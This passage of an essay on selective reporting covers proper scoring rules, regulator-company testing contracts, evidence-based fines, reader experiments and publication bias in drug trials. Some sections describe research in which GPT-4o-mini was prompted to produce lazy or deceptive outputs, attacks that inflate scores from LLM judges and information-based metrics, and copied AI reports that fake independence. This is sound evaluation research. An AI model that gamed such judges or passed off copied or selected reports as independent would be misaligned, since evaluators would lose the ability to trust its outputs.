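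An evaluator who sets the questions can prevent this by scoring every skipped question as a forecast of 50%, which gives a score of 0.25. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, nobody can expect to gain by skipping. But forecasters who write their own questions can still lower their average by adding easy ones. Eight more questions as easy as the first would bring the average for all ten down to 0.067.

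Deleting forecasts after the outcomes are known does more damage, because honest forecasts then no longer get the best score. A forecaster who can do this can give every event a probability of 100%, delete the failures, and keep a perfect score of zero. One who honestly says 60% and deletes the same failures gets 0.16. A scoring rule is therefore proper only if the choice of which forecasts to count doesn't depend on how they turned out.

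### Charging companies for the test

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a regulator who pays for experimental evidence instead of stated probabilities. Suppose a drug company can spend $10 million on a trial that gives a useless drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million and runs the trial. If there are then 20 useless drugs for every useful one, and 80% of the useful ones are approved, there will be 20 × 0.05 = 1 useless approval for every 0.8 useful ones, so 56% of approved drugs will be useless.

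The remedy is to make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. Before the trial, the company picks a reward function f from a menu. It then pays the cost C, obtains data Z, and receives a licence to earn at most f(Z) from the drug. A company with a useless drug cannot expect a profit if the average of f(Z) is at most C under the null hypothesis, which is the condition for f(Z)/C to be an e-value. Conversely, any reward function that keeps useless drugs from being profitable on average must be an e-value multiplied by C.

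A company with a useful drug would choose an all-or-nothing reward. If the trial costs C and the company can earn at most R, its best choice is a test with a false positive rate of C/R. A $10 million trial then has a false positive rate of 1% for a $1 billion market and 10% for a $100 million market. The regulator gets a stricter test for the larger market without having to know its size.

Bates and colleagues also estimated what a company could expect to make from a placebo under three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming trials cost $50 million in total.

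| Condition for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected profit if approval is worth $10 billion | Expected profit if approval is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial, significant at the 1% level | 0.5% | $0 | $450 million |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.94% | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last rule is equivalent to letting the company count only the better of its two trials, and a placebo is 79 times as likely to pass under it as under the first rule. Bates and colleagues consider it looser than the agency's usual practice, though they note that the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one nonsignificant trial. Their estimates leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug. Bates and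 colleagues also assume that the company knows whether its drug works, which it seldom does.

The contract assumes that the regulator sees the data from the trial the company paid for. The contract can still deter a company that hides failed trials, provided each trial costs the full amount. Suppose a company with a useless drug secretly repeats the test with a 1% false positive rate until it succeeds. This takes 100 trials and costs $1 billion on average, which is what approval is worth. Other rewards of this kind also leave the company no expected profit, by the argument used earlier for the largest of several e-values.

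This protection disappears if attempts are cheap. If the company could reanalyse old data for $1 million instead of treating new patients, and each reanalysis had its own 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would cost $100 million and leave a profit of $900 million. Even when hiding failures earns the company nothing, the regulator still receives a successful trial that is much weaker evidence than it appears.

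Later contracts give the company more choices. In a version by Bates and colleagues for trials with several stages, the company pays for each stage, and each result multiplies the value of its licence, so a bad result reduces that value. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes contracts that offer different companies different combinations of cost, p-value threshold and reward. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) mentions a contract that protects users of AI services against a provider that secretly switches them to a weaker model.

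### Why a likelihood ratio rewards exaggeration

A contract that deters companies with useless drugs may still encourage the others to exaggerate. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a reporter who knows the true average effect μ and must claim a value m before the experiment. The experiment produces a measurement X, which is normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ. The likelihood ratio for an effect of m over no effect is

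exp(mX/σ² − m²/(2σ²))

If the evaluator pays this amount for each dollar the experiment cost, a reporter with no effect expects only to break even. To find what other reporters expect, we need the average of exp(mX/σ²), which for a normal distribution is exp(mμ/σ² + m²/(2σ²)). The terms in m² cancel, leaving an expected reward of

exp(mμ/σ²)

This increases with m for any positive μ, so every reporter with a real effect does best to claim the largest effect the contract allows.

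Paying the logarithm of the likelihood ratio removes this incentive. The expected payment is then

(mμ − m²/2)/σ² = [μ² − (m − μ)²]/(2σ²)

which is largest when m = μ. The table shows both rewards for a true effect of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Claimed effect | Expected likelihood ratio | Chance that the ratio exceeds 1 | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 60% | 0.125 |
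| 1 | 1.65 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 31% | −1 |

An exaggerated claim usually loses money but occasionally pays a great deal. These rare large payments dominate the average likelihood ratio, but taking the logarithm greatly reduces their weight.

The logarithm can be negative, however, so the reporter has to pay the evaluator when the data contradict the claim. A reporter who claims an effect of 1 and then measures −2 owes 2.5, and there is no upper limit on the debt. Ramdas designs a reward that never goes below zero:

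1 + η[K(X − m) − K(X)], where K(x) = exp(−x²/(2a))

K is a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on a, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the payment is at risk. The reporter earns more if the measurement is close to the claimed effect and less if it is close to zero. A reporter with a positive effect maximises the expected reward by claiming exactly μ, even if nobody knows how noisy the measurements are.

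A rule that works without knowing the noise is useful because a reporter could lie about the noise too. Suppose a likelihood-ratio contract used the reporter's own figure for σ. A reporter whose true effect was zero, but who claimed an effect of 1 and reported a standard deviation of 0.8 when it was really 1, would expect to receive $1.55 for every dollar spent.

Ramdas's reward never reaches twice the cost of the experiment, however strong the evidence, so he combines it with another payment that grows with the evidence but doesn't depend on the claim. His proofs assume that the reporter makes the claim first and then runs an experiment the evaluator can verify. He calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle", and leaves open what happens if the reporter can also choose when to stop.

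### Withholding the losing runs

The logarithmic reward also fails if reporters can hide runs. If the true effect is zero but a reporter claims an effect of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, each run pays X − 0.5, where X is the run's result. The reporter therefore loses 0.5 per run on average.

Now suppose the reporter can look at X before deciding whether to submit the run, and that runs cost nothing. The reporter submits only the profitable ones, where X is above 0.5. This happens 31% of the time, and the other runs pay nothing. If φ is the standard normal density, the average payment per run, counting the hidden ones, is

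φ(0.5) − 0.5 × P(X > 0.5) = 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309 ≈ 0.2

An average loss of 0.5 has become a gain of 0.2, though every measurement the evaluator sees is real.

Hiding runs also changes which claim is most profitable. Without hiding, a reporter whose true effect is zero does best by claiming zero. If the same reporter can discard losses, the best claim rises to about 1.2, and for a reporter whose true effect is 1 it is about 1.7. Exaggeration becomes profitable again because the reporter no longer bears the losses that made unlikely bets unattractive.

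As with the drug trials, hiding runs stops being profitable if each run costs enough. A reporter with no effect can make at most about 0.2 per run by hiding runs, so each run would have to cost more than that in the same units. Recruiting patients may cost enough to deter hiding, but rerunning a simulation probably doesn't.

### Fining informed parties who hold back

If several parties know the truth, an evaluator can check each one's report against the others'. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a government deciding whether to approve, shrink or scrap a construction project, depending on whether the threat to the environment is low, medium or high. The construction firm wants approval and an environmental group wants the project scrapped, but both know the threat is medium.

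The firm wants to hide its evidence that rules out a low threat. The environmental group wants to claim that the threat is high, and nobody has evidence to disprove this. But if the threat were high, both parties would have proof of it, so the lack of proof counts against the claim.

Each party states the level of threat and submits evidence, and the government fines them for certain false or conflicting claims. Banerjee and colleagues show how to set the fines so that, in every equilibrium, the government makes the right decision and nobody pays a fine. This is possible if and only if, whenever two situations call for different decisions, at least one party has different evidence available in each. Unlike the unravelling argument, the result doesn't require the government to know what the parties want, only the most they could gain from a different decision.

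The fines work against withheld evidence because the government knows what evidence each party would have in each situation, all the parties know the true situation, and each can submit all its evidence at once. A government that knows a study must exist can penalise its owner for not producing it, but it would be much harder to penalise a company for hiding an experiment that nobody expected.

Banerjee and Chen (2022), in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, study what happens when the parties may or may not have the evidence. Their example is a plaintiff who sometimes has a document ruling out low damages. She has it 60% of the time if the damages are medium and 40% of the time if they are high. Suppose the damages are medium but she wants a high award. If she shows the document only two-thirds of the times she has it, the court sees it with probability

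0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

Banerjee and Chen call it a perfect deception when a plaintiff with low damages can show the same evidence, equally often, as an honest plaintiff with high damages. No system of fines or payments can reliably prevent this, because everything the court sees is equally likely in both situations. They prove that a court can always reach the right award if and only if no perfect deception makes one situation look like another that calls for a different award.

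Even a slight difference in the available evidence can be enough to separate true claims from false ones. If a plaintiff with high damages occasionally had a document proving that they were high, a plaintiff with medium damages could no longer imitate her perfectly. The court could then let the other party bet against a plaintiff's claim of high damages. Banerjee and Chen compare this to someone who knows that a deck of cards is missing one black card and offers to win $0.99 on a red card and lose $1 on a black one. The bet loses half a cent on average with a full deck but gains about 1.5 cents when the black card is missing, so it is worth making only if the claim that the deck is full is false.

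Fines alone can become impractically large when evidence seldom exposes a lie. If a lie gains someone $1 and evidence exposes it 10% of the time, the fine has to be at least $10. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by asking the parties to forecast each other's evidence and paying them according to a proper scoring rule. They present this mechanism mainly to establish when the problem can be solved at all, not as a practical procedure.

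### Scoring reports by what they share

Sometimes nobody has evidence that the evaluator can check, so the evaluator can only compare reports. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, propose this for text written by AI systems. They ask a language model whether two summaries come from the same source, rather than which is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model identifies correctly plus the share of mismatched pairs it identifies correctly, minus 1. A model that gets 80% of matching pairs and 90% of mismatched pairs right gives a score of 0.7, while random guessing gives zero.

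One scoring rule estimates how much information two people's reports share. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, neither person can increase this shared information by altering their report using only what they already know. Leaving something out is one such alteration, so in theory it can't raise the score, and it will usually lower it if the other report includes the missing material. But there may be no reward for including something the other person leaves out, so the score gives little protection against omissions that suit everyone. It also can't detect anything that was missing from the source.

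Robertson and Koyejo argue that bounded measures of information resist gaming better than unbounded ones. Their score is based on total variation, which has a maximum of 1, whereas the more familiar Shannon mutual information has no maximum. They prove a limit on how much shared information an evaluator can certify from N pairs of reports without making assumptions about how the reports are distributed. If 1/k is an allowance for error, the limits are

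total variation: 1 − 1/(2kN²)

Shannon information: log(2kN²)

With 1,000 pairs and k = 20, the limit for total variation is almost exactly 1, so the limit hardly matters. The limit for Shannon information is 17.5 nats (about 25 bits), and raising it by 1 nat requires 1.65 times as many pairs. The theorem gives a reason to prefer total variation when reports share a lot of information, but experiments are needed to show whether people find this bounded score harder to manipulate.

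Robertson and Koyejo instructed the language model GPT-4o-mini to complete translation, summarisation and peer-review tasks in about 30 ways, some faithful and others lazy or deceptive. They then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways, such as changing the case of every fifth character or inserting markers at regular intervals. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a pair containing a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. It also shows the effect size, which is the gap between good and bad summaries in standard deviations.

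| Method | Ranking accuracy before | Ranking accuracy under attack | Effect size before | Average change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 7.23 | −1.48 |
| Shannon information | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.62 | 2.52 | −2.05 |
| GPPM, an earlier method of comparing reports | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 3.76 | −0.19 |
| Language model judging quality, with the source | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 2.70 | −0.77 |

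Total variation was best at ranking the summaries under every attack, which supports the argument. But its effect size fell more than GPPM's, and all four attacks raised its scores, so manipulation could still be rewarded.

A summary can also share information with its source and still be inaccurate. On news articles, summaries containing invented conspiracy theories scored 0.62, almost the same as human-written summaries at 0.64. The language-model judge did far worse, giving the summaries with conspiracy theories 0.70 and the human-written ones 0.23. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a reporter who adds many details from the source to a summary to increase the overlap. They note that the data processing inequality does not rule out this tactic.

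Other work confirms that language-model judges are easy to manipulate. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), these judges agreed with human ratings better than other conventional metrics did. But in one set of tests on four judges, each judge gave significantly higher scores for between 18 and 26 combinations of dataset and manipulation.

### Many reports from one source

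Rewarding agreement is risky when reporters can copy each other, since a copy agrees perfectly with the original. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studies this problem in systems that send one document to many AI agents and then combine their answers. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many.)

Suppose a report on a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If two reports say yes and the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is still 70%. If they are independent, it is

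0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

The evaluator sees the same two reports in both cases, so any probability based only on those reports will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of the cases.

More generally, reports derived entirely from one source cannot together contain more information about the world than the source does. Additional reports may still help if each agent misreads the source slightly. Suppose the source differs from the truth by a random error with variance σ², and each agent adds an independent error with variance ν². The average of m reports then has an error variance of

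σ² + ν²/m

If the error shared by all reports and the independent error in each report both have variance 1, the error variance of the average report falls from 2 with one report to 1.03 with 32, and can never fall below 1. An evaluator who treated the 32 reports as independent would calculate an error variance of 2/32, or about 0.06. Agents that share an underlying model may also make similar mistakes, which would raise the minimum.

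Bara tested this by having agents based on a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos. An evaluator treated the reports as independent and computed 95% intervals from them. With one report per memo, the intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the intervals became so narrow that they contained it only 26% of the time. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, they contained it 93% of the time, so the shared source caused the problem rather than the number of reports.

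Removing reports that look alike is a poor solution. Bara tried a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports presented their content differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of original sources changed fourfold, and that smaller difference could have been chance.

The limit on information still applies if someone shows only some of the reports, as long as they choose which to show using no information beyond the source. But the limit covers only what an evaluator can learn from the reports, so a naive reader can still be badly misled. In the example with variances of 1, the highest of 32 estimates would exceed the source's own figure by about 2.1 on average.

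An evaluator who knows which reports share a source can correct for the overlap, but reporters who want to seem independent have a reason to hide or falsify that information. Bara leaves open how to make them disclose it truthfully.

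## Experiments on how readers treat selected evidence

Evaluators would need fines and scoring rules less if they could discount for missing evidence on their own. The unravelling argument assumes that they do, and that they infer the worst from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Those who withheld more expected receivers to be more lenient, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, so senders gained by hiding bad news.

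### Numbers that never come to mind

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how people treat evidence when they know the rule used to select it. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start, so ignorance of the rule could not explain any misjudgment of the numbers they weren't shown.

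In one task the first number was 150, and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But a participant who had guessed "above 100" could work out that both hidden numbers were below 100, and such numbers average 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus two 70s standing in for the hidden ones, and their average answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers averaged 119.4, about halfway between the correct answer and the naive one.

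The other seven tasks gave similar results. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely, the second group scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. The second group could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

But few people made half the correction. Across three versions of the experiment, just over half of the participants used a method consistent enough to identify, and 87% of these either got the answer exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers. The same report can therefore completely mislead one committee member without misleading another.

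Enke tested whether people who got it wrong had noticed that evidence was missing but found the correction too difficult. In this test, participants saw four numbers chosen at random, while four others were hidden. Because the choice was random, participants did not have to correct for selection, and they knew the average value of a hidden number. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see.

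He also made the visible numbers harder to average without changing the hidden ones. In both the easy and the hard version, anyone who had guessed "above 100" knew that every hidden number was 70. The high numbers were all 130 in the easy version, and 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the hard one. People neglected the hidden numbers substantially more in the hard version, even though they spent longer on it. A short on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they could not see reduced neglect by about half. These results suggest that many participants never thought about the missing numbers, which would also explain why knowing the reporting rule helped them so little.

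### When a person does the selecting

In Enke's experiment, a computer selected the evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gave that choice to people with a motive to mislead. They recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University and made each a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. A yellow urn had these proportions in reverse.

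The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it. The sender could then show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more the higher this probability was, while a proper scoring rule rewarded receivers for accuracy. Both knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

Suppose the sender may show one ball and shows an A. If this was the only ball drawn, the probability of a red urn is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If it was the best of ten, the probability of a red urn falls to 60%, because ten draws include at least one A 99.7% of the time from a red urn and 65% of the time from a yellow one. With 50 draws, even a yellow urn yields at least one A 99.5% of the time, so the A is almost no evidence of the urn's colour.

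Receivers adjusted their guesses in the right direction. After seeing an A, they put the probability of red at 82% on average when the sender had drawn one ball, and at 64% when the sender had drawn 50. The correct answer in the second case could differ from 50%, because some senders did not show their best ball. Farina and colleagues compared each guess with how often the same report had come from a red urn. The table gives the average error in percentage points for the last 15 rounds. Positive numbers mean that receivers were too optimistic.

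| Balls drawn | Balls the sender may show | Error, all reports | Error when the sender showed the maximum | Error when the sender showed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | Too rare to measure |
| 50 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | Too rare to measure |
| 3 | 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | Too rare to measure |
| 50 | 3 | 12.1 | 11.3 | Too rare to measure |

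Receivers did best when they saw every ball. (The −3.3 and 4.7 are not statistically distinguishable from zero.) They did worse when senders showed nothing or showed only selected balls, and the errors in these two cases were mostly of similar size. But senders with one ball showed nothing only about a third of the time, whereas senders with 10 or 50 balls almost always had something good to show. Selection therefore caused more error overall than silence.

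The errors were also larger for worse-looking reports, so part of the optimism may just be reluctance to give very low answers. Farina and colleagues allowed for this by comparing reports with the same average grade, counting an A as 4 and a D as 1. In these comparisons, the error was 6 to 15 points larger when the sender had 10 or 50 balls to choose from than when the sender had no spare balls.

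The same comparison shows that receivers should have lowered their guesses by 26 to 43 points, depending on the session, but lowered them by 17 to 28. This is about two-thirds of the correct discount in three of the four cases and four-fifths in the other. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of readers who correct fully and readers who take everything at face value would produce this pattern of errors, which fits the two groups Enke found.

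### Senders who would not mislead

Receivers would have been worse off if every sender had exploited them. Most senders showed their best balls most of the time, but a minority did so only when the urn was red, and often showed their worst balls when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call this minority deception-averse. Among senders who could show three balls out of ten, 9% were deception-averse, and they earned about 32 points per round, while the more strategic senders earned 60.

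These senders made the reports more informative than the theory predicts. With one ball shown out of 50, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and an ideal reader's guess was 0.06, but with the reports senders actually sent it was 0.38. The actual receivers' guesses had a correlation of 0.23 with the colour. An A from a large pool was still informative because a few people refused to use it dishonestly, and a reader who assumed everyone was dishonest would have ignored that information.

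The experiment also bears on the claim by Di Tillio and colleagues that selection can help an evaluator who knows how many results the reporter had. With three balls shown, raising the number drawn from three to ten made the reports more informative, increasing the ideal reader's correlation from 0.73 to 0.82. Actual receivers failed to use the added information, and their correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.62, a change that was not statistically significant.

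Requiring senders to show the maximum number of balls would change little when they have many to choose from, because they nearly always do so already. The rule might help when senders have no more balls than they can show. Farina and colleagues simulated it for senders with a single ball. The correlation between the colour and the receiver's guess stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if receivers also became better at interpreting the ball. The gain was small partly because the rule also stops senders who are averse to deception from hiding a misleadingly good ball.

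Letting senders show more balls had a larger effect, but only when the pool was small. With ten balls drawn, the correlation was 0.26 when senders could show one and 0.62 when they could show three. With 50 drawn, where three favourable results are nearly as easy to find as one, the correlation was 0.23 when senders could show one and 0.15 when they could show three, and the difference was not significant.

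### Feedback and knowledge of the motive

Feedback helped in some experiments but not in others, perhaps because participants learned different things from it. Enke had 75 people complete six practice tasks and then told them the true average and what their answer would have earned. They neglected the hidden numbers as much as people who had not practiced. Someone who answers 130 and learns that the truth was 110 can blame the error on bad luck, because the feedback does not reveal which numbers were missing.

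After each of the 30 rounds, Farina and colleagues showed receivers every ball the sender could have chosen. In many sessions receivers became more sceptical over time, but the errors in the table remained after at least 15 rounds of this feedback. Readers of published research may eventually learn that a finding was wrong, but they rarely see the results its authors left out.

Selection can also mislead people when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied an investment game in which participants could learn from the outcomes of other people's investments. Participants neglected selection, and the bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. To see why, suppose half of all projects succeed, but investors have a tip that is right 80% of the time and fund only the projects it favours. Then 80% of the funded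 projects succeed, and a newcomer who looks only at these will greatly overestimate a random project's chance of success. If the investors had chosen at random, the newcomer would have seen the correct rate of 50%. Barron and colleagues also found that the bias was milder when people's information was more correlated.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, used simulated Bayesian listeners to explore whether readers do better when they consider the reporter's motive. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker is trying to inform, while a vigilant one allows that the speaker may be trying to persuade and considers what else the speaker could have said. If most patients had improved, the investigator would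 have had good reason to report it, so "some" suggests that most did not.

Credulous listeners learned quickly from helpful speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners came closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade, but they took longer, so suspicion slows learning when the speaker is honest.

These results describe ideal reasoners, but the people who received evidence in the urn game were too optimistic even though they knew that senders wanted a high guess. Knowing the sender's motive therefore does not lead everyone to discount the evidence enough.

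### Rejecting evidence that does not fit

A reader who doesn't know the reporter's motive might instead distrust any result that fits badly with other evidence. In 2011 physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it contradicted relativity, and the error turned out to come from a faulty fibre-optic connection. But this kind of distrust can also let mistakes persist. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron was slightly off because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air, and for years researchers played down or dismissed more accurate measurements that disagreed with his.

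In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin use these cases to introduce a simulation that tests when such filtering works. The simulated world is a Bayesian network, a set of events with probabilities linking them. In a textbook example, clouds make rain more likely and the use of a sprinkler less likely, and either can wet the grass. The simulated agents know which events influence which, but must estimate the probabilities from repeated observations. Some agents accept all the evidence, while others reject any that would make their beliefs less coherent. Trpin and Justin then measure how far each agent's final probabilities are from the true ones.

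One of their measures of coherence divides the probability that several things are all true by what it would be if they were independent. In the textbook example, clouds and rain each occur half the time and occur together 40% of the time, so their coherence is

0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6

Filtering made agents more accurate when much of the evidence was simply wrong, but it led them away from the truth when there was little noise or when the evidence was systematically biased.

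The weather example suggests why coherence is a poor defence against selective reporting. Suppose a reporter who wants to exaggerate the link between clouds and rain leaves out every rainy day without clouds, which is 10% of all days. Among the remaining days, clouds occur on 5/9, rain on 4/9, and both on 4/9. The coherence of clouds and rain rises to

(4/9) / (5/9 × 4/9) = 1.8

The edited record is more coherent than the complete one. A reader who has accepted the edited record may reject the missing days when someone produces them, because adding them would make the record less coherent.

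### Language models as readers

There is less evidence on how language models treat true but selected results. The judges that Robertson and Koyejo tested preferred news summaries containing invented conspiracy theories to human-written ones, but there they failed to penalize false statements. A judge that sees only the best three of 50 results has no false statement to detect, so a warning, access to the source or an opposing advocate may not help it as much as they would help a judge shown a fabrication.

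The urn game could be adapted to test this. A model would see the same A ball in every trial, but the experimenter would tell it either that the ball was the only one drawn, which makes the correct answer 82%, or that it was the best of ten, which makes it 60%. The experimenter could then add a warning about selection, the full list of balls, or an opponent who shows the worst ball, testing each separately to measure how much closer it brought the model to the correct answer. Giving the same warning when the ball was chosen blindly would show whether the warning improved the model's reasoning or only made it more pessimistic.

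### Regulators, reviewers and buyers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums, about $30 for a 75-minute session in the urn game. Regulators have far more at stake, but that alone may not solve the problem. People in Enke's harder task spent more time on it yet neglected the missing evidence more, and a drug application is much more complicated than six numbers. Regulators also have experienced staff whose job includes asking what is missing, which may help more than an on-screen reminder.

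The experiments also make the task easier than it is in real life. Farina and colleagues told receivers how many balls the sender had drawn, so that any errors would come from poor reasoning and not from a wrong guess about the number. A journal reviewer usually has to guess how many analyses the authors tried. The reviewer's errors could be larger than those in the laboratory, or smaller if not knowing the number makes the reviewer more suspicious.

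Evaluators outside the laboratory can also respond in ways that participants could not. The urn game randomly matched people with new partners every round, so senders had no reputation to protect. Receivers could not ask to see another ball. A buyer can stop dealing with a supplier who hides defects, and a regulator can refuse an application until the company supplies the missing data.

Some field evidence suggests that the problem persists in ordinary markets. Farina and colleagues cite studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which businesses concealed more than the unravelling argument predicts. This could happen because customers read too little into a missing grade or because they never look for one, and we can't tell which from the amount of concealment alone.

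## Selective reporting in medicine and the social sciences

Measuring selective reporting requires a complete list of results to compare with the published ones. Such lists are rare, but drug regulation produces them. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure. Anyone can then look for the same trials in medical journals.

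### Antidepressant trials at the FDA and in journals

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with journal articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA considered 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive.

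The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the complete data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

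Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) later repeated the comparison, under the same main title, for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 51% | 50% |
| Apparently positive in journals | 94% | 71% |
| Negative trials that appeared as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Advantage over placebo, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
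| Advantage over placebo, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% is 4 trials out of 37, because the update classifies one of the older trials differently.)

All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs were published as positive. Of the 15 negative ones, 7 were published as negative, 6 were never published, and 2 were published only in a joint paper that reported a benefit. The joint paper combined the two trials and switched to a different method of handling dropouts, which made the combined result significant. Its abstract gave this result, while the disappointing results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the planned method, the advantage over placebo was only 0.10, with p = 0.27.

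Reporting seems to have improved, but the evidence comes from only four drugs. Two of them account for all eight of the missing or misleadingly reported trials, so the result may largely reflect the habits of a few companies. The inflation also disappears if we count only the doses that the FDA clearly approved, because the advantage is then 0.33 in both records. But this is a weaker test, because the approved doses mostly succeeded and companies had little reason to hide their results.

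Turner and colleagues credit much of the improvement to trial registration, which medical journals began to require in 2005 and a 2007 US law made compulsory for many trials. They add that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have produced the same improvement without these rules. Enforcement of the law has been weak, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines has not been collected.

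### Switching outcomes

People can learn from a register that a trial exists, but researchers can still choose which of its measurements to publish. Outcome switching means reporting outcomes other than the planned ones without disclosing the change.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for selective reporting in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's original protocol or, if there was none, its registry entry. They accepted any disclosed change, since there are often good reasons to change a plan.

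Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported in papers on 67 trials with the outcomes that had been planned. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the trials and sent the journals a letter about each of those trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received.

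These figures count all undisclosed changes, whether or not they made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which eight studies examined this question and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. Registration made the switches detectable, but checking a single trial took one to seven hours, which few readers would spend.

Franco and colleagues made a similar check in the social sciences, using studies run by Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US programme that keeps the original questionnaires. They found that about 40% of the resulting publications left out at least one experimental condition, and about 70% left out at least one outcome.

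### Registration with and without a plan

In psychology, preregistration normally includes an analysis plan. In economics, researchers can register a trial with little more than a brief description, and a full analysis plan is optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this difference to study the effects of registration and analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before the trials ended, 44 of them with a full analysis plan.

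Brodeur and colleagues used the caliper test, which compares the number of results just above the threshold for significance with the number just below it. Without selection or manipulation, these numbers should be similar, so an excess just above the threshold is suspicious. They also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

Registration alone made almost no difference. Significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones among registered trials and 1.67 times as likely among unregistered trials, and the caliper test showed no significant difference between the two groups either. One reason may be that the registrations were often vague or incomplete. About a third of the results in articles on registered trials concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention.

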